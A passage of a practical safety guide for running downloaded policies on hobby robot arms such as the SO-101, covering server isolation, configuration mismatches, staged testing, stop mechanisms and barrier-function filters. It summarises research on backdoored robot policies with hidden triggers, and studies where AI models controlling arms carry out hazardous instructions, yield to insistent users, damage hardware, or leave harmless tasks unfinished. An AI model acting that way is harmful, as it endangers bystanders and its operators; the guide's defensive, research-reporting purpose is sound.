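5. Stop the server at the end of the session.

The port number needs checking too, because a firewall rule copied from an article may block the wrong port. Hugging Face's examples use 8080, while SecureLayer7 gives 50051 as the default.

A private network such as a VPN protects the server less than a tunnel does, because every device on the network, including a visitor's laptop, can usually reach the server. Resecurity also recommends running the server in a restricted container without administrator rights. This is easy on a separate graphics computer, since the policy server needs access to the checkpoint and the graphics card but not to the arm's USB port.

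None of these measures protects the robot's computer from the server. A tunnel to a stranger's machine gives that stranger a private, encrypted route to the arm. Until the client's code no longer uses pickle, owners should connect the robot only to a server they control, even just to try a policy.

### Whether the policy fits the arm

A policy for the wrong set-up may load without warning. Policies for the SO-101 and Koch arms both output six numbers, one for each motor, so a check that only counts outputs would pass either policy. But the same numbers put the two arms in different poses.

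A LeRobot checkpoint usually contains a `config.json` file, which lists the policy's inputs and outputs, and a training configuration, which names the dataset. The dataset's `meta/info.json` gives the robot type, joint names and recording rate. A reader can answer most of the questions in the table from these files.

| What must match | Where to look | What a mismatch does |
|---|---|---|
| Robot type and joint order | policy configuration, dataset information | commands reach the wrong joint or mean a different pose |
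| Joint units | range of values in the dataset | some joints turn too far or not far enough |
| Camera names, views and image sizes | policy configuration, dataset videos | the policy misjudges where things are |
| Normalisation statistics | files saved with the checkpoint | every command shifts or changes size |
| Calibration | often unpublished | a joint has a constant error |
| Command rate | dataset information | the arm moves too fast or too slowly |
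| LeRobot version | policy's page, date of upload | the policy fails to load, or uses old zero positions |

**Units.** LeRobot can express an SO-101's joint positions in degrees or on a scale from −100 to 100, and the two are easy to confuse because their values are nearly equal at some joints. With the average ranges from NVIDIA's calibration check, one unit is 1.03° at the shoulder lift, 0.98° at the elbow and 1.02° at the wrist bend, but 1.20° at the base and 1.8° at the wrist roll. If an arm set to degrees runs a policy trained on the other scale, its up-and-down movements look almost right. But when the policy outputs 50 for the base, the arm turns 50° instead of 60°, and a gripper 35 cm away misses by about 6 cm. The joint readings contain the same error, so only the camera images could show the miss. If the dataset contains any arm joint value beyond ±100, it is in degrees.

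The camera names on the command line must match the names that the policy uses for its inputs, but a camera with the right name can still show the wrong view. Hugging Face's example for the robot client defines two cameras, `laptop` and `phone`, and gives both the device number 0. Anyone who copies it without changing the numbers requests the same camera twice. The computer may also swap the numbers after a restart, and the policy would then receive the wrist view in place of the overhead one.

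**Normalisation.** Policies work with rescaled numbers, and the software converts them back with statistics from the training data. In one common form, the command for a joint is

$$a = \mu + \sigma\,\hat a ,$$

where $\hat a$ is the policy's output and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that joint's commands in the dataset. With statistics $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ from another dataset, the error is

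$$a' - a = (\mu' - \mu) + (\sigma' - \sigma)\,\hat a .$$

Suppose the mean is 10° too high, the standard deviation is 30° instead of 20°, and the policy outputs 1.5. The joint then goes 25° too far, which puts a gripper 35 cm from the joint about 15 cm off target. This mismatch can happen when someone copies the weights file into a new folder without its statistics files.

**Command rate.** A policy trained at 30 commands a second but run at 60 finishes each 50-command chunk in about 0.8 seconds instead of 1.7. If the servos can keep up, the arm moves twice as fast and hits with four times the energy. A speed limit in the servos prevents this, although the arm will then lag behind the policy's commands.

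With the motors switched off, an owner can test several of these at once by opening the first frame of a training episode, moving the arm by hand into the pose shown, and comparing its six joint readings with the recorded ones. Matching a pose by eye is probably accurate to within 5° or 10°. A difference of 90° at the elbow points to the old zero positions, and a reading with the opposite sign points to a reversed joint. The owner can also put the frame beside a live image and move the cameras until the two match.

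### Running MolmoAct2 without fine-tuning

MolmoAct2's checkpoint for the SO-100 and SO-101 is a good example, because the red-cube command in the July release post runs it on an arm that was not in its training data. The post gives no success rate for the checkpoint and no list of conditions the owner's set-up should meet, though it refers readers to a longer deployment guide.

The command specifies two cameras, each with 640 × 480 images at 30 frames a second. It names them `cam0` and `cam1`, so the owner can't tell from the command which one should look down at the table and which should sit on the wrist. It also omits `--robot.id`, the name that LeRobot uses to find an arm's calibration file. An owner who has calibrated an arm under a name should add that name, or the software may ask for a new calibration or use the wrong one.

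It also leaves the relative target limit unset, so the first command from an untested policy can send a joint to the far end of its range. Adding `--robot.max_relative_target=5` limits the relative target to 5° for each arm joint and 5 units for the gripper. Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)* opens with a similar command for a Koch arm, also without a limit.

The checkpoint has a built-in calibration correction, presumably because much of the community's data predates LeRobot's change of zero positions. The owner therefore shouldn't also apply the conversion for old recordings. Doing so would shift the shoulder and elbow by 90° a second time and cause the same half-metre errors that the conversion is meant to prevent.

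The 38,000 training episodes for this version came from many people's robot arms. That variety probably helps the policy handle a new table or a slightly different camera angle better than a policy trained in one room, but it doesn't make the policy any safer around people.

### What a policy's page discloses

LeRobot can upload a finished checkpoint to the hub when training ends, so a policy can appear there without anyone having described it. Hugging Face's basic training example includes a setting to turn off this upload. The resulting page may have little beyond an automatic description, a licence and the name of the dataset, but the policy's files also include the number of outputs, the camera names and the image sizes, which the software writes automatically.

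The files omit much of the information needed to judge physical risk. They don't record whether the follower had 7.4-volt or 12-volt servos, or which torque and speed limits applied during the demonstrations. The calibration file normally stays on the maker's computer. The number of training steps measures only the length of training, so it doesn't indicate how often the arm knocked something over. If the page reports a success rate, the owner still needs to know how many attempts it covers and whether the tests used the arm that supplied the training data.

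Missing details can be a reason to reject a policy. If the page names no dataset, or the dataset is private, the owner can't check the units, command rate or camera views without letting the arm move. For a simple task such as moving a cube, recording 50 demonstrations on the owner's arm may take less time than working out a stranger's set-up. It also removes most of the mismatches in the table.

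The files on a hub page can also change after the owner has checked them. A command that names only the maker and the policy normally fetches the latest version. The owner can ensure that the arm runs the files they inspected by downloading one specific revision to a local folder and running the policy from there.

### Policies trained to misbehave

A backdoored policy behaves normally until a trigger chosen by an attacker appears in its input. Researchers have built such policies as tests. *BadVLA* (2025) reports that backdoored VLAs failed in nearly 100% of trials when the trigger was present, with little effect on their ordinary performance. The backdoor also survived further fine-tuning. In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (2025), the trigger was an object in the robot's view. When the object was present, the policy carried out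 the attackers' chosen movement in 97% of cases, and its success on normal tasks didn't fall.

Both studies used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a Franka arm, which is much larger than an SO-101. The lighting and cameras stay the same in simulation, so the rates might be lower on a cheap arm with loose gears. But a less reliable backdoor would still be dangerous, and there is no obvious reason why a small arm's policy would be immune.

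Fine-tuning is therefore not a way to clean a downloaded policy. SmolVLA's usual fine-tuning, for example, changes only the action expert and leaves the vision and language layers unchanged. A worried owner can instead train ACT on their own demonstrations. ACT may start from a standard image-recognition network, but it doesn't inherit anyone else's robot policy.

Inspecting the files won't reveal a backdoor. The weights of even a small VLA are 450 million numbers with no readable meaning, safetensors stores harmful weights as faithfully as good ones, and the hub's scanners look for malicious code. Ordinary trials help only if the trigger happens to turn up. If it appears by chance in a fraction $q$ of runs, the probability that $n$ runs all miss it is

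$$(1-q)^n .$$

If a trigger turns up in one run in a hundred, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in 100 test runs and about a 5% chance that it won't appear in 300. If the trigger is an unusual object that is never on the owner's table, it won't appear however many runs the owner does there.

There seems to be no public report of a backdoored robot policy spreading through a model hub. For a hobbyist, a mismatched camera or a badly recorded dataset is a far more likely cause of a sudden wrong movement. Low torque and speed limits on the servos protect equally against malicious and mistaken commands. Code execution needs the strictest check because it is the only one of these faults that can remove those limits.

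### Checklist before the first run

1. Download one fixed revision of the checkpoint to a local folder and run only that copy.
2. Confirm that the weights are in safetensors format. Don't allow custom code or install a plugin from someone you have no reason to trust.
3. Update LeRobot and the libraries it uses, then search the policy server and robot client for `pickle.loads`.
4. Run the policy on the robot's own computer if it fits there. Otherwise keep the server on 127.0.0.1 and connect through an SSH tunnel.
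5. Read the policy's configuration and confirm the robot type, the joint order, the camera names and the image sizes.
6. Find the training dataset and check its units and command rate. Reject the policy if neither its page nor its files identify them.
7. Put a frame from the dataset beside a live image from each camera, and adjust the cameras to match.
8. With the motors off, copy a recorded pose by hand and compare the six joint readings.
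9. Add the arm's calibration name and a relative target limit to the command, and read the torque limits back from the servos.
10. Clear people and fragile objects from the arm's reach before starting physical trials.

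## Testing a policy on the arm in stages

A policy whose specifications match the arm can still drive the gripper into the table, and the owner can find that out only by running it. The safest way to test it is to start where a wrong movement can't hit anything, then add one risk at a time.

| Stage | Set-up | What the owner should see before going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No movement | Recorded images as input, with the arm's power supply unplugged, or a simulator | Predicted positions start near the recorded pose, roughly follow the demonstration and stay within each joint's range |
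| 2. Empty table | Low torque and speed limits, nothing within reach, everyone at least a metre away | 20 runs in which the arm touches nothing |
| 3. Soft objects | Foam copies of the task's objects, same limits | 20 attempts without a harmful contact |
| 4. Real task | The real objects, with the limits the owner will keep | 50 attempts without a harmful contact |
| 5. Deliberate changes | One change at a time to the lighting, the object's position or the wording | 20 attempts per change without a harmful contact |

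A harmful contact here is one that could have hurt a hand or a face in the same place. Examples are hitting something that isn't part of the task, pressing down on the table for more than about a second, and throwing an object out of reach. A phone video catches most of these, and a log of the servos' load readings shows when a joint pushed hard. The run counts are judgement calls. After any change to the checkpoint, calibration, cameras or limits, the owner should go back to stage 2.

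### Recordings and simulators

The first stage needs only a short script and no connection to the arm. The script gives the policy each image and its joint readings from an episode in the training dataset, then saves the action chunk the policy returns. The owner plots these predictions against what the demonstrator did next. Wrong units or missing statistics show up as a constant offset or a jump in the first command. SmolVLA and similar policies start each prediction from random noise, so it's worth running every frame several times to see how much the predictions vary.

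Testing a policy on recordings can't show how its errors build up, because every image comes from the demonstrator's path rather than the policy's own. It is also a poor way to choose between two checkpoints. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) trained ACT policies for an SO-101 they had built. As one policy trained, its error on unseen demonstrations rose from 0.26 to 0.30, which usually means a model is getting worse. On the arm, however, the policy went from approaching the cube without grasping it to completing the task.

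In a simulator, the policy's movements do affect its next inputs. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 75 simulated tasks in five groups: grasping objects by a suitable part, working with a person, avoiding objects on the table, avoiding a hand that holds something in mid-air, and refusing dangerous instructions. Each group has three levels, and the hardest uses conditions absent from the safety training, such as new obstacles, new hand poses or reworded instructions. An attempt fails at once if the robot touches a protected object or the gripper's force exceeds a set limit.

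Cui and colleagues fine-tuned eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, which a motion planner had generated from a few poses that people chose. The table gives success rates for five of the VLAs, from the easiest level to the hardest.

| Policy | Grasping | Working with a person | Avoiding objects | Avoiding a hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 79 / 59 / 35% | 85 / 89 / 83% | 58 / 63 / 57% | 55 / 59 / 51% |
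| GR00T N1.6 | 65 / 51 / 19% | 75 / 85 / 73% | 55 / 49 / 53% | 51 / 55 / 50% |
| VLA-JEPA | 61 / 44 / 17% | 81 / 83 / 59% | 53 / 48 / 49% | 45 / 53 / 47% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 50 / 79 / 1% | 68 / 80 / 69% | 65 / 41 / 40% | 61 / 51 / 43% |
| π0 | 35 / 38 / 11% | 26 / 30 / 21% | 1 / 11 / 1% | 3 / 5 / 1% |

In these results, the success rate does not measure safety. On the hardest hand-avoidance tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 51% of attempts and collided in 10%. Most failures involved no collision. In these, the arm typically hesitated until time ran out, got stuck in an awkward pose or went for the wrong object.

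The control experiments are more relevant to a hobbyist. Without fine-tuning, π0.5 collided in 76% of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in 80%. After fine-tuning on demonstrations without obstacles, the rates were still 60% and 64%. Most home demonstrations also lack obstacles, since few people record them with a hand in the way.

A simulated safety score is therefore most useful for rejecting a policy. If a policy hits a simulated hand in most attempts, there's no reason to expect better from it on an arm with loose gears. A good score is much weaker evidence that a policy is safe, because LIBERO-Safety doesn't simulate an SO-101, and Cui and colleagues accept that it can't fully capture real contact, hardware delays or unpredictable people. The score can also help an owner choose between two policies, but the owner can't assume the same collision rate on a real table.

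### The first movements over an empty table

For the second stage, the owner uses the starting configuration given earlier, with about half torque and 40° per second at each arm joint, and keeps a hand on the power switch. The demonstrations nearly always had an object in view, so the policy has had little training on an empty table. The same situation arises whenever an object rolls onto the floor.

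The arm's starting pose needs as much attention as the table. Telrandhe and Sharma had one policy that moved a cube from the table to a tray and another that moved it back. The first policy succeeded when they ran it by itself, but failed five times out of five when they ran the two in a loop. Every demonstration had begun from the same home pose, but in the loop each attempt began wherever the previous one had ended.

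They fixed this by returning the arm to its home pose between attempts, which takes about five seconds. Even then, the policy succeeded in only 28 of 47 attempts in the loop, compared with 10 of 10 in separate trials where a person placed the cube.

Telrandhe and Sharma logged time, joint travel and success, but not contact force, so the force of any collision during the five failures is unknown. An owner can add the same return movement before every run. It should be slow, and people should stay clear of it, because the arm follows a fixed path without using its cameras. Deliberately starting a few runs from other poses is also worthwhile, since a bump or a power cut can leave the arm anywhere.

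### Soft objects, then the real task

Testing starts with foam copies because a failed grasp is likely and foam makes it harmless. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* gives an idea of how many failures to expect. The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks and used them to train π0.5, SmolVLA, ACT and Wall-X, a VLA from X Square Robot. They then ran each policy 20 times on each task, for 320 trials.

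| Policy | Move a pen | Sort blocks by colour | Pack snacks in a box | Put a pen in a holder | Average | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 95% | 10% | 55% | 65% | 56% | 31% |
| Wall-X | 95% | 0% | 30% | 80% | 51% | 21% |
| ACT | 75% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 34% | 6% |
| SmolVLA | 70% | 5% | 10% | 45% | 33% | 3% |

The recovery rate is the share of mistakes after which the policy got back on track without help. The four policies together did so after 19 of 127 mistakes. Each cell has only 20 trials, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. For example, 19 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate as low as 75%.

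The researchers sorted the 181 failed trials into four types. They write that they assigned each trial one main type, but the percentages add up to far more than 100%, so most trials evidently received several.

| Share of failed trials | π0.5 | Wall-X | ACT | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp instability | 91% | 100% | 94% | 93% |
| Repetition loop | 91% | 100% | 92% | 94% |
| State mismatch | 46% | 62% | 98% | 70% |
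| Precision misalignment | 14% | 0% | 15% | 7% |

All four types could hurt someone, in different ways. In grasp instability, the gripper misses the object or lets it slip. The jaws could then close on a finger beside the object, or drop something heavy. In a repetition loop, the arm repeats the same movement without progress, and it could strike or pinch a hand that reaches in between tries.

In a state mismatch, the policy carries on as if an earlier step had worked. The arm may swing towards the box with an empty gripper when a bystander expects it to retry the grasp, so the main danger is that it hits them. Precision misalignment is the failure most likely to make the arm press on someone. If a pen misses its holder and hits a finger on the rim, the servos keep pushing towards their goal position, and the pen's tip concentrates the force.

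These dangers follow from the definitions, not from any recorded injury. The study did not measure contact force, so an arm could press hard on the box and still count as a success if it packed every snack. A recovery can also endanger a bystander, because the arm moves again just after it seemed to have stopped.

### People who step in to help

Failing arms also spend a lot of time moving. In Telrandhe and Sharma's first unattended session, which lasted ten minutes, the SO-101 succeeded in six of 11 attempts. The failed attempts took 242 of the 434 seconds of execution time, or 56%, partly because a failing attempt could run until the 48-second cutoff. Twice in a row, the gripper hovered 1–2 cm above the cube without going down to grasp it, and an owner who sees this might be tempted to reach in and nudge the cube.

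The researchers later compared two rules for what to do after a failure. One kept trying as long as the cube was within reach, and the other also called a person after two failures in a row. Over 51 minutes of robot time, a person stepped in 11 times, and the second rule needed about twice as much help per success. With only five sessions, that difference could be due to chance. They also found no sign that an attempt right after a failure was more likely to fail than any other.

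The important number for safety is how often a hand enters the arm's reach. Under the second rule, most of the human time went to cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach. In one session, two attempts began while someone was still moving the cube by hand. Telrandhe and Sharma excluded both as invalid and report no injury, but these two attempts should worry an owner most. After every interruption, the program should wait for a key press, and the person should step back before pressing the key.

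### Changing the light, the position and the wording

A policy that does well on the real task may depend on details the owner never noticed. In Shukor and colleagues' tests on an SO-101, SmolVLA put a Lego brick in a box 90% of the time when the brick started in familiar positions and 50% of the time when it started in new ones. ACT's success rate fell from 70% to 40%. An owner can first test positions between the demonstrated ones, then positions about 5 cm outside them.

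A policy can cause more collisions even when its success rate barely changes. When Cui and colleagues rearranged the objects in their simulated table tasks, π0.5's success rate fell only from 58.0% to 56.3%, but its collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3%. Moving the camera or the robot's starting pose raised the collision rate to 4.7%. It was 2.0% when they varied the scene, which in their software covers surface materials and lighting. Lighting changes may cause more trouble with a real camera, which also adjusts its own exposure and is subject to glare. Useful tests are switching off the main lamp, opening a curtain, and placing a lamp so that the arm casts a shadow on the object.

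Rewording the instructions affects some policies far more than others. On tasks that involve working with a person, VLA-JEPA succeeded in 81% of attempts at the easiest level and 59% at the hardest, which used reworded instructions. π0.5 went from 85% to 83%. The owner can try three or four everyday wordings of the command, and one that asks for an object that isn't there. ACT takes no instructions, so an owner using it can skip this test.

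Another useful change is to place a stuffed glove beside the object. The policy may ignore the glove, avoid it or try to pick it up. If the arm touches the glove even once, people have a clear reason to keep their hands away from the running arm. An arm that never touches the glove may still touch a real hand, because a hand moves in ways that a glove doesn't.

### How many clean trials are enough

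The formula used earlier for backdoor triggers also applies here: if each trial has a chance $p$ of a harmful contact, $n$ independent trials are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean series still allows at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} .$$

| Clean trials in a row | Highest rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
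| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Twenty clean trials, the number in several of the stages above, are therefore still consistent with a harmful contact rate as high as about one run in seven. They are enough to catch an often dangerous policy before it reaches the next stage, but not to show that a policy is safe. Supporting a rate below 1% takes about 300 clean trials. If one harmful contact occurs, the owner needs about 470 trials in total to support the same claim. The owner can't get the same confidence by changing nothing and restarting the count after each contact until there are 300 clean trials in a row.

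Three hundred trials are feasible for a short task. Telrandhe and Sharma's arm made 79 attempts in 51 minutes. At that pace, 300 would take a little over three hours, plus the time people spend helping. The owner should split the trials into several sessions so the servos can cool.

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble later use. Three hundred runs with the same cube and lamp are little evidence of how the policy will behave in a different room, and ordinary runs can't expose a backdoor if its trigger never appears. A 1% rate also isn't low, because someone who runs such a policy 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one harmful contact. Even a test series with no harmful contacts therefore doesn't justify giving up the one-metre distance.

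### Chat models that control the arm

A general chat model that moves the arm through function calls should go through the same stages. It also needs tests of its judgement, because it may identify a task as dangerous and do it anyway.

The models' physical skill is improving quickly but remains uneven. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three models a function that sends a gripper to a chosen position and angle. In the RoboDojo simulator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts and ranked above all 40 public robot policies. That ranking did not predict its safety on real arms, where it repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged hardware. The researchers therefore halted the tests. Nobody was hurt.

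Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, tested nine models on a real two-armed robot, using six tasks with 20 trials each. Their software kept each command within the arms' limits and capped how far the arms could travel in each move. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 48.4%, counting partial credit for unfinished tasks. Between July and October 2026, the record score doubled about every 54 days.

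Models in these trials knocked objects off the table, and one squeezed a pen lid, which shot out of reach. GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its grasps. Gemini 4 Argon reasoned so slowly that an arm sometimes overheated while holding itself up. An SO-101 could overheat in the same way, so a slow model should leave the arm in a resting pose between calls.

The test software is free. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes its command limits, its return to a home pose between trials, and a function that lets a model refuse a task and give a reason. Owners who write their own functions would benefit from copying all three.

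Models call the refusal function less often than they should. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven models five hazardous instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a screwdriver in a toaster. The models refused 73% of the requests in a text conversation. On a real robot, six of them refused 18% of 612 trials when they commanded gripper positions. Three of those six were also tested commanding joint angles, and they refused 41% of those 252 trials.

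Some models didn't recognise the object, while others named it but didn't identify the consequence. In the 174 runs where a model went along with the burner task, no model mentioned pressure, explosion or fire. Only 12 of the 214 refusals came after the task had begun, so an owner can't count on a model to detect the danger partway through.

Simulation predicted these refusals well. The same six models refused 19% of the time with a simulated gripper. The decision to refuse depends on images and words, which a simulator can reproduce more easily than friction and contact. An owner could therefore trust a simulated test of a model's judgement more than one of its movements.

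*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) studied harmless-sounding instructions in dangerous scenes, such as lighting a candle just below a curtain. Over eleven tasks, six models chose the unsafe action in 14% of episodes when asked in a chat what a robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. The three models with downloadable weights caused the increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80%, and Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a powerful home computer, from 42% to 90%.

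Three closed models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, showed no measurable increase. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that every model refused less often once it controlled a robot. The two studies used different tasks and functions, so it's hard to tell which result would hold on an SO-101.

In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before it acted. Many models also gave in when a user insisted, and a simple reassurance was usually enough. The two GPT models never gave in, but they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished when they controlled the arm.

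An owner can test a model's judgement by giving it an unsafe instruction with harmless props, such as an empty spray can beside an unplugged hotplate, and can press a little if it refuses. If the model tries to obey, the owner has good reason not to rely on its judgement. A refusal is weaker evidence that its judgement is reliable, because the model may fail to recognise the next object. Real aerosols, blades and battery packs should stay out of the arm's reach whatever the result.

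## Monitoring a running policy and stopping the arm

Even a policy that passes every test will sometimes make a wrong movement, so the owner needs a way to stop the arm quickly without causing a second accident. Cutting the power stops the arm from pushing but lets it fall if it is raised. Holding the arm in position prevents the fall but can leave someone's hand trapped under it.

### Ways to stop an arm

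| Stop | If the computer freezes | A push on someone | A raised arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key that pauses the policy | fails | may continue | stays up |
| Key that ends the program | fails | ends, with LeRobot's default | can fall |
| Software command that releases servo torque | fails | ends | can fall |
| Switch in the motors' power lead | works | ends | can fall, unless the arm has brakes |
| Separate stop circuit that holds position | works | may continue | stays up |

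Most recording modes in LeRobot's rollout program have stop keys. Escape ends the session, and in the takeover mode described below, the space bar or a foot pedal pauses the policy. Hugging Face lists no keys for the basic mode, so the owner probably has to press Ctrl-C to stop the program.

A pause can leave the arm pressing on someone, because the servos keep driving towards their last goal positions. A safer pause would set each joint's goal to its present position, which removes most of the push, and then move the joints back a few degrees to make room for the person's hand.

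### Torque release on disconnection

When a LeRobot session ends normally, the SO-101's driver disconnects and switches off the servos' torque. The setting that controls this, `disable_torque_on_disconnect`, is also on by default for Koch, LeKiwi, OpenArm and the reBot B601, according to Hugging Face. It is off for Reachy 2, and the Unitree G1's configuration doesn't have it.

If the program crashes or the USB cable comes out, the release command may never reach the servos, so the arm can stay rigid instead of going limp as it can after a normal exit. Restarting the program after a crash is also risky because the driver is designed to switch off the torque when it connects, which is safe only if the arm is resting. The owner should therefore support a raised arm before reconnecting.

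The fall of an SO-101 is mild. By the earlier estimates, the outstretched arm's centre of mass is about 18 cm from the shoulder. If the arm falls from upright to horizontal, it releases at most

$$E = mgh = 0.49 \times 9.8 \times 0.18 \approx 0.9\ \text{J},$$

slightly more than the upper estimate for a full-speed swing. Friction in the 345:1 gears slows the fall and may hold the arm up in some poses. An owner can find out by raising the arm over a cushion and releasing the torque.

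The same friction makes it harder to push the arm away. Mecademic's *Safety* rates the risk of sustained pinning by the company's small industrial arm as low because a person can easily push its joints back. The SO-101's joints resist more, but owners turn each one by hand during calibration, so an adult with a free hand should be able to open the unpowered gripper.

### Which stop suits which robot

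A switch in the follower's power lead is the best main stop for a light arm such as the SO-101. Cutting the power ends any push, and the arm's fall is unlikely to injure anyone unless the gripper holds something sharp or hot. The switch must interrupt the motors' supply, because unplugging the USB cable leaves the motors powered. Its current rating should match the supply, and it should be within the operator's reach but outside the arm's. A switched extension lead also works, although the adapter's stored charge may power the motors for a moment longer.

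Seeed's *Safety Notes* advises stopping the task first and disconnecting the power once the arm has stopped. That order protects a held object, but it is wrong when the arm is pressing on someone or no longer responds to the program.

A heavy arm such as the 5.5 kg OpenArm releases about 16 J if its centre of mass drops 30 cm, even with an empty gripper. For most faults, its owner needs a controlled stop, in which the motors slow the arm and lower it onto a support before the power goes off. DGUV prefers this method for protective stops on vertical machine axes, partly because it reduces brake wear. A power switch is still necessary in case someone is trapped, and OpenArm's *Safety Guide* says to install it at a safe distance from the arm. Anyone who uses the switch should expect the arm to drop, and a second person should support the arm if they can do so safely.

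Brakes reduce this problem. UFactory's xArm has brakes in its joints that hold the pose during a power failure, although the arm drops slightly in an emergency stop. But a braked arm can keep someone trapped. Doosan Robotics' *Other Safety Measures* describes a mode that releases the brakes while the motors are off, so that people can move the joints by hand. The owner of a braked arm should practise that procedure before anyone needs it. Some expensive arms also go limp in an emergency stop. In the forum thread *How to prevent YuMi arms from going limp during e-stop*, a user of ABB's two-armed YuMi complains that it drops costly parts.

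Cutting the power to a standing humanoid is likely to make it fall, and the 30 kg robot in the earlier example released about 180 J when it fell. A power switch is usable if a strap from an overhead frame holds the robot up. Without a strap, the first stage of a stop should command the robot to crouch or sit, and people should stay outside the area where it could fall.

### Stops that don't depend on the policy's computer

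A stop that runs on the same computer as the policy is not enough on its own, because that computer can freeze, lose its connection to the arm or run an attacker's code. Beam Bots, an open-source robot framework, accordingly ranks a physical switch that interrupts the power as the first protection, followed by a hardware watchdog and then software.

A watchdog is a timer that stops the robot when commands stop arriving. Barrett's WAM arm shuts down after 16 milliseconds without communication, according to Barrett's *WAM Safety Features and Cautions*. The motors of I2RT's YAM arm have a 400-millisecond timeout. According to mjbots' *moteus reports mode 11*, the company's motor controller stops accepting commands after a timeout and damps the motor's movement. The damping should make an arm sink more slowly than if it went limp.

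Watchdogs matter even more for robots with wheels. Hello Robot's *Watchdog on joint velocity* explains that the base of its Stretch robot used to keep moving after the user pressed Ctrl-C. The watchdog now stops the base after one second, though at 0.5 m/s it could travel 50 cm in that time. None of the SO-101 servo settings described earlier provides such a timeout, so an SO-101 owner would need to add a separate microcontroller and relay. A watchdog triggers only when commands stop arriving, so it won't stop a policy that keeps sending bad ones.

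A red button may also depend on software. On Stretch, Hello Robot uses a background program to pause the gripper and wrist servos when someone presses the stop button. That program doesn't run with every tool, so the button may have no effect on those servos. Owners can test their own stop in a few minutes:

1. Run a slow movement over an empty table with a cushion under the arm, and use the power switch. The arm should go limp.
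2. Repeat the movement and force the program to quit without cleaning up, for example with `kill -9` on Linux. The servos will probably keep holding.
3. Use the power switch again. If the arm stays rigid, the switch is in the wrong lead.

### Workspace boundaries and contact detection

The simplest automatic check rejects any command that would take the gripper outside a chosen box. LeRobot has a script for finding that box. The owner moves the arm through the space the task needs, and the script prints the highest and lowest positions the gripper and joints reached. Hugging Face describes these bounds as limits for training by trial and error, so a deployed policy may not stay within them. LeRobot's rollout interface accepts a custom step that processes each action, which is a sensible place to add the check.

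The box that limits the arm's motion needs a margin for position error, roughly 4 cm until someone measures the error. Checking only the gripper's position can miss the elbow leaving the box, and no fixed box protects a hand inside it.

A program can detect contact by checking for a joint that has stopped short of its goal while the servo's load reading rises. A reasonable first rule for an SO-101 is to stop the arm if a joint is more than 10° from the position the policy requested and has hardly moved for 0.3 seconds. The rule needs to use the policy's request from before the relative target limit shortens it. With a 5° limit, the driver never sends a goal more than 5° from the joint's current position, so a rule based on that goal would never trigger.

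The 10° threshold is a guess that the owner has to tune. A loaded shoulder normally rests several degrees below its goal, and a lower threshold could flag that sag as a collision. The gripper needs its own rule because every successful grasp looks like a blocked joint. OpenArm's torque readings should allow a more sensitive check. Contact detection can't prevent the first impact, because the program reacts only after the arm has touched something, but it can shorten a squeeze.

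### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function changes a command before contact, and only as much as a chosen safety condition requires. The condition is a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state $x$ that is positive or zero when the state is safe. In the notation of Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, the filter takes the policy's command $u_{\text{vla}}$ and solves

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u-u_{\text{vla}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x)\ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

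The inequality limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. The function $\alpha$ increases with $h$ and is zero at the boundary, so the limit tightens as the robot approaches the boundary.

Suppose the base joint of an SO-101 must not turn past 60° because someone is sitting on that side. The margin is $h = 60° - \theta$. If the command $u$ is the joint's speed, then $\dot h = -u$. With $\alpha(h) = 10h$, the value Hu and colleagues used, the inequality becomes

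$$u \le 10\,(60° - \theta).$$

If the policy commands 40° per second, the filter doesn't change the speed until the joint reaches 56°. It then limits the speed to 20° per second at 58° and 10° per second at 59°, and blocks further movement in that direction at 60°. The barrier therefore slows the arm before it reaches the boundary, whereas a simple clamp on the joint's goal would let it get there at full speed.

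The calculation assumes that the joint moves at the commanded speed. On an SO-101, the program would have to convert each speed into a small change of position and add an extra margin for play and delay in the joint.

A moving hand is harder to protect. If the hand is a distance $d$ from the arm and approaches at speed $v$, the condition on the arm's speed toward the hand, $u$, is $u \le 10d - v$. When the hand approaches at 1 m/s, the arm must stop by the time they are 10 cm apart. At 5 cm, the arm would have to retreat at 0.5 m/s, but no available command satisfies this because the suggested speed setting lets one joint move the gripper only about half that fast.

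### AEGIS and SafeLIBERO

Hu and colleagues used this idea to build AEGIS, a filter that works with an existing VLA without retraining it. A vision-language model uses the camera image and the instruction to identify the single most dangerous obstacle. An object detector finds that obstacle in the image, and depth measurements from two viewpoints locate it in space. The software then fits one ellipsoid around the obstacle and another around the gripper, and the barrier function keeps them apart.

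AEGIS needs depth cameras, their exact positions relative to the robot, and a correct choice of which obstacle to avoid. Its mathematical guarantee holds only if the ellipsoids representing real objects fully enclose them. The guarantee also covers only the gripper assembly, so the arm's elbow can still hit something.

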